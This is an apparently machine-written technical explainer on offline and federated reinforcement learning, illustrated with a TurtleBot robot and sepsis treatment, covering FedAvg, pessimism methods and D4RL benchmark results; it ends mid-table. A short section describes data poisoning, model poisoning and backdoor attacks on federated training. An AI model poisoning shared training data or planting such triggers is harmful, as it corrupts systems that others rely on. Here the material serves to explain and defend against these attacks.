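# Offline and federated reinforcement learning from many data sources, and its exposure to poisoning

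## What is being learned, from what data, and who holds it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards, numbers that score the consequences of its actions. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The program usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, such as treatment records or a robot's driving history. In the federated version, several parties train one policy together without sharing their logs. No party can inspect the others' data, which leaves the shared policy exposed to poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data or of the messages that the parties exchange.

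Rengarajan, Ragothaman and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set up a small case of this kind with the TurtleBot3 Burger, a two-wheeled robot that has to reach a target point without hitting an obstacle. They trained four policies in a simulator and let each drive the real robot. One reached its targets but ran into obstacles, one could avoid an obstacle only at one fixed position, one had not fully learned to cope with obstacles in varying places, and one drove to the goal without a collision. The experiment had twenty clients, parties that each keep their own log and send models or summary statistics to a central server. Each client held only 300 data points, all from one of the four policies. The intended application is cleaning robots in different houses, where one robot may never meet enough different situations to learn from, and its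 log of positions and distance readings is close to a floor plan of somebody's home.

*Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning* (2025) notes that hospitals also often have too few records to train reliable models alone, and that privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe strictly limit sharing. *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied fluid treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using 25,568 patient histories from nine care units. All nine units' data came from one public database, MIMIC-IV, so the experiment simulated the separation between them.

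### The task and the log

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

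For the TurtleBot, the state consists of its position, its heading and the distances that its laser scanner measures. The action is a forward speed and a turning speed. The designers wrote the reward by hand. The robot receives +100 for coming within 10 centimetres of the target along each axis, −100 for a collision and −10 for leaving the permitted area. At all other steps, the reward falls as the errors in distance and heading increase, and rises with the free space around the robot.

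A log is a list of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The robot's row below uses invented numbers, and the patient's row follows the sepsis data.

| | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | at (0.50 m, 0.20 m), heading 0°, obstacle 2 cm ahead | forward at 0.2 m/s for 0.1 s, no turn | −100 | at (0.52 m, 0.20 m), heading 0°, touching the obstacle |
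| Patient | weight, temperature, blood pressure, haemoglobin, potassium | one of three doses of intravenous fluid | between 0 and 1, higher when blood lactate is lower | the same measurements four hours later |

Lactate is a proxy for survival, which doctors care about but which can't guide them from one four-hour step to the next. The behaviour policy is the policy that chose the logged actions. For the patients, it is whatever the doctors on duty did, and nobody can write it down as a formula.

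A policy $\pi$ is good if it earns a high return, the sum of all rewards along a run with later rewards counting for less. Its expected return is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}R(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Rengarajan and colleagues use 0.99. At that setting the +100 for reaching the target is worth about 37 to a robot that is still 100 steps away.

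The return scores a whole policy. To choose between actions the program needs something finer, the Q-function, which gives the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}R(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\;\big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\big].$$

Estimating this from single transitions looks hopeless, since each one covers a tenth of a second and the sum runs over the whole future. The Bellman equation gets round the difficulty by splitting off the first step:

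$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi$ takes there. Suppose the run ends with the collision in the table. The value of driving forward in that state is then −100. If the step before it earned −1, its value for a policy that keeps driving straight is −1 + 0.99 × (−100), which is again −100. Repeated over many transitions, this calculation carries the cost of the crash back to the moment when the robot could still have turned.

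Actor-critic training implements these formulas with two neural networks, a critic that estimates the Q-function and an actor that represents the policy. Training alternates between policy evaluation and policy improvement. In policy evaluation, the program draws a batch of transitions from the log, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with its current estimates, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. In policy improvement, it adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimated values. In the generic algorithm that Levine and colleagues give, the states for policy improvement come from stored data but the actions come from the current actor, so the critic must estimate values for actions that may not appear in the log. This is one form of distribution shift, the mismatch between the log and what the learned policy would encounter.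 Most offline methods counter it with some form of pessimism, lowering value estimates or restricting actions where data is scarce.

### Learning without acting, and without sharing

In online reinforcement learning, the policy being trained repeatedly collects new data and learns from it. Many online methods, called off-policy, also keep old transitions in a buffer and reuse them. Offline reinforcement learning (called "batch" reinforcement learning in older papers) learns only from a buffer of existing data. The generic algorithm of Levine and colleagues becomes offline when the buffer is filled with the log beforehand and the number of new interactions is set to zero. People usually train offline because collecting new data would be expensive or dangerous, as it would be if a clinic let a half-trained policy treat patients.

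An offline program cannot fill gaps in its logs. If no log contains a run through a narrow doorway, the program cannot try one. It also cannot run its policy to measure its own progress. *Beyond Easy Clients* (Tun, Thwal and colleagues, 2026) describes eight simulated robots trained in a federation that learns online. Each robot runs the shared policy for some test episodes before local training and its own updated policy afterwards, so that the server can weight the robots by how much they improved. In the TurtleBot case, neither the clients nor the server had any information about how good each log was.

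If the twenty owners trusted one another, they could pool their logs into one file of 6,000 transitions and train a single actor and critic on it. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed an alternative, which it named "federated learning", for models that predict text or sort photos on mobile phones. The data stays on the device, and only model updates are sent. *Federated Offline Policy Optimization with Dual Regularization* (2024) argues that offline reinforcement learning suits federated learning better than online reinforcement learning does, because federated learning already handles static data such as records of human driving or doctors' diagnoses.

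Clients can send summary statistics instead of models. In the hospital method of Zhou and colleagues, each site first learns from its own records, the sites then share their summary statistics once, and each site uses them to update its policy.

Keeping the log local protects it less than one might expect, because the model updates sent out can still reveal a good deal about the data. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it. But they also note that for one simple kind of text model, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed.

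### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging (FedAvg), which is still the baseline against which others compare their methods. A round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current model parameters $\theta^{t}$ to the clients, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each client $i$ starts from those parameters and trains on its own log $\mathcal{D}_i$, typically for several passes. The TurtleBot clients made 20 passes per round.
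3. Each client sends its new parameters $\theta_i^{t}$ back.
4. The server averages them, weighting each client by the size of its dataset:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\sum_{i}\frac{|\mathcal{D}_i|}{|\mathcal{D}|}\,\theta_i^{t},\qquad |\mathcal{D}|=\sum_{i}|\mathcal{D}_i|.$$

The result goes out at the start of the next round; the TurtleBot training ran for 100 of them.

Take three robots with logs of unequal length, and follow one parameter, which stands at 0.50 in the server's model when the round begins.

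| Client | Transitions | Weight | Parameter after local training | Weight × parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| New server model | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 0.51 |

Client A's training moved the parameter furthest, but the average hardly shifts because A has little data. With equal weights, the result would have been 0.63. Some papers, including one by Tun and colleagues, describe FedAvg as giving every client the same weight. The two versions give the same result when all logs are equally long, as in the TurtleBot case, where each client counts for one twentieth. The server repeats this calculation for every parameter. The TurtleBot networks have two hidden layers of 256 units, so the connections between those layers alone account for 65,536 parameters.

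The weights depend only on how much data each client has. If client C's 600 transitions came from the policy that runs into obstacles, C would still get 60 per cent of the weight in the new model. Qiao and Yue (2026) make this objection to size-based weights in *FORLER*. Rengarajan and colleagues found that plain averaging can produce a policy worse than the ones being averaged.

Each round starts by giving every client the same parameters, because averaging the parameters of neural networks can fail when the networks started from different ones. Two networks can compute nearly the same function with quite different parameters, and the average of those parameters may compute nothing useful. McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different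 random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did markedly better on the full training set than either network alone.

Reinforcement learning adds a choice that the phone applications did not have, because clients train two networks, an actor and a critic, and can share either or both. Tun and colleagues average the actors and leave each critic with its client. In Qiao and Yue's method, clients upload their critics, and the server uses them to train a policy on its own dataset. In *FOVA* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2025), clients send both networks.

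### Why honest clients disagree

Two clients may hold very different logs because their behaviour policies differ or because their environments differ. The behaviour policy determines the action taken in each state and, through those actions, affects which states appear in the log. The environment determines the reward and the next state that follow each action.

The twenty TurtleBot logs differ in the behaviour that produced them. Rengarajan and colleagues assume that all clients share the same transition probabilities and reward function, and that every statistical difference between the logs comes from the policies that collected them. Qiao and colleagues also assume a single shared decision process, which lets them define the quality of a client's data as the expected return of its behaviour policy. Under this assumption, one policy can be the best for every client. A client whose log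 shows only collisions has poor evidence about the same environment the other clients are in.

Environments can differ as well. The same speed command moves a robot less far on thick carpet than on tiles, so two honest robots will log different next states for the same state and action. Zhou and colleagues let both the transitions and the rewards vary between hospitals, with one part of the reward common to all sites and another specific to each. They also put no restriction on the behaviour policies, so sites can differ in both environment and behaviour policy.

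When clients' environments differ, a single shared policy is a compromise. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studies clients that learn online in environments with different transitions, and seeks the policy with the best average return across them. It proves that its averaging algorithms converge to suboptimal solutions, with a shortfall that depends on how much the environments differ. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts the paper's further proof that no single policy can be optimal in all such environments.

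Most offline federated methods assume that only the behaviour policies differ between data sources. This may be reasonable for cleaning robots of the same model in similar flats, but it is doubtful for hospitals, where patients and staffing vary by site. Rengarajan and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation of their work.

### The attacker's vocabulary

A client may also disagree with the rest because somebody has tampered with it. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by changing the −100 reward for a collision to a positive one, and the client then trains on the altered log as usual. In model poisoning, the client sends the server a crafted update instead of an honestly trained one. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes this as the stronger attack, because the update need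 not be one that ordinary training could produce. Either method can be used for an untargeted attack, which degrades the model's performance in general, or a targeted one, which, according to *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), causes errors on chosen inputs and preserves good performance elsewhere. The most prominent targeted attack is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *FAROS* (2026) attributes its stealth to the model's normal behaviour on all clean inputs. A robot with a backdoor would pass every driving test that did not include the trigger. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything and may collude with others, an assumption that covers faulty hardware as well as malice. McMahan and colleagues explicitly left clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their paper, and the FedAvg formula contains no check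 on the updates clients send.

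## How can a policy be learned from a fixed log?

An online actor-critic method often fails when trained unmodified on a log, even a clean log from a single client. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested one such method, DDPG, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, they trained two DDPG agents side by side on the same transitions. The first agent chose the actions that produced the transitions, and the second only learned from the record. The second agent did much worse in every trial.

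In two further experiments, an offline agent learned from a million transitions, collected either by a DDPG agent that explored with a lot of random noise or by a fully trained one. The offline agent again did worse than the agent that had gathered the data. With the trained agent's data, it soon began choosing actions that an expert would not take, and its value estimates diverged. Fujimoto and colleagues called the cause extrapolation error, meaning that the critic gives unrealistic values to state-action pairs that are not in the log.

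### How one wrong estimate spreads

Suppose the TurtleBot faces an obstacle and can turn left, turn right or drive straight on. The log holds 99 left turns and 24 right turns from this state, and no robot drove straight on. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Times in the log | True value | Critic's estimate | Penalty | Estimate minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 99 | 60 | 58 | 6 | 52 |
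| Turn right | 24 | 40 | 43 | 12 | 31 |
| Straight on | 0 | −100 | 75 | 60 | 15 |

The critic's estimates for the two turns are close to the truth because they were fitted to logged rewards. The log contains nothing to correct the estimate for driving straight on, so that estimate depends on what the network learned elsewhere, perhaps on open floor where driving straight on led to high rewards. Here the estimate is 75. Policy improvement moves the actor towards the action with the highest estimate, so the new policy drives into the obstacle.

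The Bellman update then carries the error backwards. In the state one step earlier, driving forward earns −1 and leads to the obstacle. The critic's target for that action is −1 + 0.99 × 75 = 73.25, but the correct value is −1 + 0.99 × 60 = 58.4. If the earlier state also offers a detour with a value of 65, the robot should take it. The inflated target makes it drive forward instead, even though the log covers both actions well. The error shrinks by only one per cent with each step back.

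A robot learning online would soon correct this overestimate. It would drive straight on, crash and record −100, and the next round of training would lower the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the robot to try things it knows little about. Offline, nobody tries the action, so the estimate stays at 75.

*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that even if the critic's errors average zero, taking the maximum of its estimates produces an overestimate. If three actions are each worth 50 and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, the highest of the three is 60 seven times out of eight, and its average is 57.5. The errors are also likely to be largest where data is scarce, so the algorithm tends to choose the actions with the least data in the log.

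Fujimoto and colleagues describe two problems besides missing data. A few samples of a random transition can bias the estimate of where an action leads, and training gives most weight to situations that are common in the log, which may be rare under the new policy. During training, unfamiliar states cause less difficulty than unfamiliar actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the Bellman update only uses values in states that the log contains. Unfamiliar states become a problem after training, when the robot's new choices take it to places that no logged run visited.

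### Pessimism and coverage

The penalty in the table is 60 divided by the square root of one plus the number of times the action occurs in the log. Subtracting it makes turning left the highest-scoring action again. But the penalty depends only on how often an action was logged, so the robot would still have turned left if driving straight on had led up a ramp and was really worth 90.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) turned this idea into an algorithm with a proof, pessimistic value iteration. It works backwards from the last step of the task. At each step $h$, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it subtracts a penalty from the usual Bellman estimate:

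$$Q^{\text{low}}_h(s,a)=r^{\text{est}}_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}^{\text{est}}\big[V^{\text{low}}_{h+1}(s')\big]-\Gamma_h(s,a).$$

The first term is the reward estimated from the log, the second is the pessimistic value of the next state, averaged over the action's possible outcomes as estimated from the log, and $\Gamma_h$ is the penalty. The offline algorithm subtracts this penalty, whereas online methods often add such a term to encourage exploration.

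The proof needs a penalty at least as large as the estimation error. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires that, with probability $1-\xi$, the error stay within $\Gamma$ for all states and actions at once. The penalty of 60 in the table happens to restore the right choice, but it doesn't meet this condition because the estimate for driving straight on is wrong by 175.

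With a valid penalty, a short calculation shows what pessimism buys. Consider a single decision. Write $\tilde{Q}$ for the estimate before the penalty, $a^*$ for the truly best action and $\hat{a}$ for the action with the highest penalised estimate. Then

$$Q(s,\hat{a})\;\ge\;\tilde{Q}(s,\hat{a})-\Gamma(s,\hat{a})\;\ge\;\tilde{Q}(s,a^*)-\Gamma(s,a^*)\;\ge\;Q(s,a^*)-2\,\Gamma(s,a^*).$$

The outer inequalities hold because no error exceeds its penalty, and the middle one holds because $\hat{a}$ has the highest penalised estimate. So the loss is at most twice the penalty on the best action, however bad the estimates for other actions are. Over many steps, the same argument bounds the loss by twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The log therefore needs to cover only what a good policy does.

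Single-policy concentrability measures how well it does so. Let $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that the best policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^{\mu}(s,a)$ the share that the behaviour policy $\mu$ spends on the same pair. The coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$C^{*}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}.$$

| Situation and action | Share of the best policy's steps | Share of the log | Ratio |
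|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, straight on | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Obstacle ahead, turn left | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 |
| All other logged pairs | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |

Here $C^*$ is 10. A log of 6,000 transitions would contain about 120 left turns at an obstacle, as many as the best policy would produce in 600 transitions. Estimation error typically falls with the square root of the number of samples, so the penalty on that turn is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with a log of the same size from the best policy. If the log contained no left turns at all, $C^*$ would be infinite and the guarantee would give no finite bound.

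Older theory often required a log to cover every possible policy. This log would fail, because a policy that drives into obstacles uses a pair that the log lacks, so its ratio is infinite. Requiring coverage of only the best policy avoids this problem. When many clients hold logs, the corresponding condition applies to an average over the clients, so one log can fill a gap in another. Thin coverage also makes an attack easier, because a few false records can outweigh the honest ones for a rarely logged action.

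### Staying near the logged actions

Counting works when states repeat, but a robot's position and laser readings almost never repeat exactly, so methods that train neural networks need a substitute for the count. In batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), Fujimoto and colleagues used a generative model to generate actions resembling those in the log, and used the critic to select among slightly adjusted versions of them.

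Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found something much simpler. They started from TD3, an online actor-critic method, and added one term to the actor's objective. Their method, TD3-BC, chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{2.5}{\text{average of }|Q|}.$$

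The squared term is behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions without regard to reward. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the balance between reward and imitation the same when rewards are rescaled.

In this example, steering is −1 for left, 0 for straight on and +1 for right, and the Q-values average 50, so λ is 0.05. If every logged robot turned left at the obstacle, turning left scores 0.05 × 58 = 2.9 and driving straight on scores 0.05 × 75 − 1 = 2.75, so the cloning term narrowly prevents a collision. But if half the logged robots turned left and half turned right, driving straight on has the smallest average squared distance from the log, so the cloning term favours a collision. This can happen when logs from several sources are pooled, because each source may have a different safe way around the obstacle.

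In Fujimoto and Gu's tests on one graphics card, TD3-BC trained in 39 minutes, while CQL, the method described next, took 4 hours 11 minutes. Replacing the constant 2.5 with 2 or 3 made practically no difference, but 1 and 4 hurt performance on some tasks. The drawback of TD3-BC is that the policy stays close to the behaviour in the data. A robot that learns from poor drivers is pulled back towards poor driving, even where the critic's estimates are good.

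### Lowering the values of unlogged actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the actor alone and changes the critic. In the version of Kumar and colleagues that resembles the table most closely, the critic minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat{\pi}_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Bellman error})^2,$$

where $\hat{\pi}_\beta$ is the behaviour policy as the log shows it and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is a soft maximum, a smooth formula that stays close to the largest Q-value when one value stands out. For the estimates 58, 43 and 75 it is almost exactly 75. The average over the logged turns is 55.1, so the bracket comes to about 20. Training shrinks it mainly by lowering the 75, since no logged reward holds that number up, whereas the Bellman error keeps the two turns near their observed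 values.

Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the critic's values, averaged over the policy's actions, are with high probability no higher than the policy's true value. The critic may still overestimate individual actions. The basic proof also assumes that the log contains every action at least occasionally in each logged state, which isn't true in the obstacle example.

When actions are continuous, CQL cannot sum over all of them and must sample some at every update, which is one reason training takes four hours. CQL also included other changes, such as a different network architecture and an initial phase of pure imitation. When Fujimoto and Gu removed these, performance fell sharply on many tasks, so it is hard to say how much of CQL's success came from the penalty.

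### Learning only from logged actions

Both remedies so far still ask the critic about actions that may be missing from the log, and then try to contain the damage. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid asking. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains an extra network $V(s)$, which estimates how much a state is worth if the robot takes one of the better logged actions there. It minimises

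$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,w\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a)\ge V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a)<V(s).\end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.5 this gives the ordinary average. A higher τ gives more weight to actions valued above $V$, and the result, an upper expectile, moves towards the value of the best logged action. For 99 left turns at 58 and 24 right turns at 43, the average is 55.1 and the 0.9 expectile is 57.6, and neither calculation uses the estimate of 75. The difference is larger when the good action is rare. With 24 left turns and 99 right turns, the average is 45.9 and the 0.9 expectile is 53.3.

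The critic then trains on the target $r+\gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error. A high target may come from a good action or from a lucky transition. Keeping the two networks separate lets the squared error average out the luck, so that τ selects only for good actions. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best policy that uses only logged actions. The fitting also becomes harder as τ rises, and they used τ = 0.9 for mazes and τ = 0.7 for walking robots.

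These two networks don't yet give a policy. IQL gets one by advantage-weighted regression, an idea that Kostrikov and colleagues trace back to 2007. The actor imitates the logged actions, each with a weight that depends on its advantage, the amount by which it beats the value of the state. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

With β = 0, this is plain behaviour cloning. If $V$ is the average of 55.1 and β is 0.1, a left turn has a weight of 1.34 and a right turn has a weight of 0.30, which raises the share of left turns from 80 per cent in the log to 95 per cent in the policy.

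Advantage-weighted regression also works without IQL, using the values of the behaviour policy. This is stable and takes little compute, but it improves on the log only once. Kostrikov and colleagues show the limit in a small U-shaped maze, where the log held one optimal run and 99 random ones. Values based on the behaviour policy fell to almost zero a few steps from the goal, because random runs rarely reach it. IQL repeats the improvement at every update, and its values stayed close to the true ones along the whole path. However, it still cannot find a good action that is missing from the log.

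### Taking the lowest of many estimates

Another substitute for counting is to train several critics from different random starting points and see where they disagree. All of them must fit the logged rewards, so they agree on logged actions, but their values for other actions tend to differ. Three critics might value the left turn at 57, 58 and 59, and driving straight on at 140, 110 and −25. Driving straight on has the higher average, 75 against 58, but its lowest value is −25 against 57 for the left turn, so a policy that compares the lowest values turns left.

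An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, built SAC-N on this. SAC-N is soft actor-critic, a standard online method, with $N$ critics instead of two. It uses the lowest critic's estimate in both the Bellman target and the actor's objective. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation σ, the lowest is on average about 0.6σ below $m$ for two critics, 1.6σ for ten and 3σ for 500. A larger $N$ therefore makes the method more pessimistic, and the penalty grows automatically where the critics disagree. An action outside the log receives only a small penalty if the critics agree on its value, which is an advantage over methods that lower the estimates for all unlogged actions.

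The trouble is the number of critics. For one Hopper dataset SAC-N needed 500. An and colleagues found that critics often slope the same way as the action moves away from the log, so they make the same mistake together and the minimum reveals nothing. Their second method, EDAC, adds a term to the critics' loss that penalises parallel slopes:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\big\langle\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\,\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big\rangle .$$

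With the extra term, fewer than 50 critics were enough on the Hopper tasks. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reduced the number of critics without that term by training on larger batches.

On that demanding dataset, a thousand updates took 44.1 seconds and 5.1 gigabytes of memory for SAC-N with 500 critics, 30.8 seconds and 1.8 gigabytes for EDAC, and 38.2 seconds and 1.4 gigabytes for CQL. Graphics cards keep the time down by running many critics in parallel, but this would not reduce traffic in a federation whose clients upload their critics, because each critic adds to the upload. SAC-N also performs poorly on small logs. On 5,000 transitions of people twirling a pen with a robotic hand, it scored 9.5, compared with 25.8 for behaviour cloning and 52.1 for EDAC.

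### What a D4RL score means

Those scores come from D4RL, a collection of datasets that has served as the standard test since 2020. Its most popular part covers three simulated robots, called halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d. For each robot there are several logs, which differ in the policy that produced them:

- *random*: a policy that picks actions at random;
- *medium*: a half-trained policy with about a third of the expert's performance;
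- *expert*: a policy fully trained online;
- *medium-replay*: everything that the medium policy experienced during its own training;
- *medium-expert*: a mixture of medium and expert data.

The score rescales the average return so that a random policy gets 0 and the online expert gets 100:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}.$$

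If the random policy earns 20 and the expert earns 3,220, a policy that earns 1,620 scores 50. Scores below 0 and above 100 are possible.

Results on D4RL show how much pessimism matters. Across 18 logs from the three robots, An and colleagues report average scores of 16.2 for soft actor-critic without any offline remedy, 49.9 for behaviour cloning, 73.7 for CQL, 84.5 for SAC-N and 85.2 for EDAC. Soft actor-critic, which relies on its own value estimates without correction, scored only 0.7 even with the expert data in hopper-expert, where behaviour cloning scored 107.7.

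In the AntMaze datasets, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The logs for the larger mazes contain few or no good complete runs, so a method must combine parts of different ones. This makes AntMaze a closer analogy than the walking robots to twenty cleaning robots that can each do a different part of the job. Kostrikov and colleagues report total scores over six mazes of 100.2 for behaviour cloning, 163.8 for TD3-BC, 303.6 for CQL and 378.0 for IQL. The last three methods scored within about three per cent of one another on the walking robots.

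The next table adds ReBRAC, a 2023 successor to TD3-BC with a deeper critic and separate cloning penalties for actor and critic. The scores come from the code library CORL, as reprinted in *UNIQ* (2026). Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) measured the training times in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, using their own fast code to run a million updates on halfcheetah-medium-expert.

| Method | hopper-medium | hopper-medium-replay | halfcheetah-medium-expert | Training time (minutes) |
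|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.5 | 29.8 | 55.9 | 1.7 |
| TD3-BC | 60.4 | 64.4 | 90.8 | 3.1 |
| IQL | 67.5 | 97.4 | 94.7 | 4.0 |
| CQL | 59.1 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 9.8 |
| SAC-N | 40.8 | 100.3 | 99.0 | 7.7 |
| EDAC | 101.7 | 99.7 | 104.8 | 20.8 |
| ReBRAC | 102.3 | 95.0 | 103.8 | 6.8 |

These numbers can differ widely between papers, even for the same algorithm. SAC-N scores 40.8 on hopper-medium here and 100.3 in the paper that introduced it. For CQL on hopper-medium-replay, An and colleagues quote 48.6 from the original paper but got 86.3 themselves. Part of the difference comes from different versions of the datasets, which authors have sometimes mixed in one table. Training times depend just as much on the code, and CQL takes 180 minutes in CORL.

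### Which methods still lead

TD3-BC, CQL, IQL and SAC-N date from 2020 and 2021, and most later work builds on them or uses them as baselines. Jackson and colleagues compared ten methods on nine D4RL datasets and found that none did well on all of them. ReBRAC came first for at least some tuning budgets on five datasets and IQL on four, and Jackson and colleagues recommend these two as starting points. Using IQL's advantage weights in ReBRAC's cloning term gave a method that beat ReBRAC at every budget on six datasets and IQL on seven. They left CQL out of their combined code because its performance did not justify its complexity.

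Jackson and colleagues mainly object to how offline methods are tuned. Many papers train policies with many different settings, run them all in the simulator and report the best. The method then depends on online testing, and its score partly reflects how many trial runs the researchers could do. Jackson and colleagues therefore limited the trials. For each method, they trained 20 policies with random settings, drew eight of them, and used a selection rule to choose one after a fixed number of test episodes. More testing did not always help. Some ReBRAC policies on hopper-medium had mediocre average scores but occasionally scored very high, and after a handful of trials the rule tended to select them.

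Methods descended from TD3-BC still produce strong results. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) keeps the recipe of a critic plus imitation and modernises nearly everything else. Its new actor can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state, so if the log contains both left and right turns, it need not average them into going straight. It averaged 74.8 across ten task groups of OGBench, a newer and harder benchmark, against 52.3 for the next-best method compared. On D4RL's AntMaze it averaged 90.2. To reach these scores, Tarasov and Katzschmann tried about 600 configurations on six tasks, then 16 combinations of two imitation weights for each new environment.

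Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained ten methods on 114 datasets from Minari, the maintained successor to D4RL, with up to 200 settings for each method on each dataset. The ten included CQL, IQL and ReBRAC, but not SAC-N, EDAC or ReBRAC-v2. Scores in this study have a different meaning because the "expert" is whatever policy produced the dataset. A score of 1 means the new policy does as well as the log's average run.

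No method performed best on every task. With continuous actions, ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, did best overall. IQL did best on data from policies trained by reinforcement learning, but worse on human demonstrations. CQL came last overall with continuous actions but third on Atari video games. Because CQL's last place contradicts the early papers, Omi and colleagues also ran the original CQL code, which performed about as well as their own version. Behaviour cloning restricted to the best runs in the log, one of the simplest and least compute-intensive methods in the study, did best on Atari.

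Tuning changed the ranking of the methods as well as their scores, with IQL overtaking BCQ only after tuning. In 92 per cent of the combinations of method and dataset, results varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds, though repeating a run with new seeds is the usual check on reliability. When 10 to 15 continuous-control datasets were selected at random, about as many as a typical paper uses, the best method differed from the best on the full set in roughly 20 to 25 per cent of cases. Beating an untuned CQL on a dozen D4RL datasets is therefore weak evidence for a federated method.

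For clients who cannot run trials, choosing settings is the harder problem. Fujimoto and Gu found that, with every offline method they tested, a trained policy's worst test episode could fall far below its average, and its performance depended on exactly when training stopped. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes TOReL, which ranks settings using the log alone. TOReL's predictions had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. This is useful progress, but the owner of a log could not have relied on the ranking on the other ten.

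## Does adding data from more sources help?

When clients are honest and share the same environment, an extra log does not hurt count-based pessimism, because more records can only shrink the penalty on an action. Suppose the extra log is as long as the first and contains nothing that the best policy would do. The coefficient $C^*$ and the number of transitions both double, so the bound on the loss, which depends only on their ratio, does not change. Methods that train neural networks have no such guarantee, and in several experiments extra data made their policies worse.

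### Ten clients with the same task

Rengarajan and colleagues gave ten clients 5,000 Hopper transitions each from D4RL. Five clients held expert data and five held medium data, and neither the clients nor the server had information about which clients held which kind. They compared four ways of training with TD3-BC, using four random seeds for each.

| Training | What the clients combine | Result |
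|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | Expert and medium clients both learned poorly, with a large spread |
| Pooled | All 50,000 transitions | A suboptimal policy |
| Averaged actors | Actors only; each client keeps its critic | Worse than training alone |
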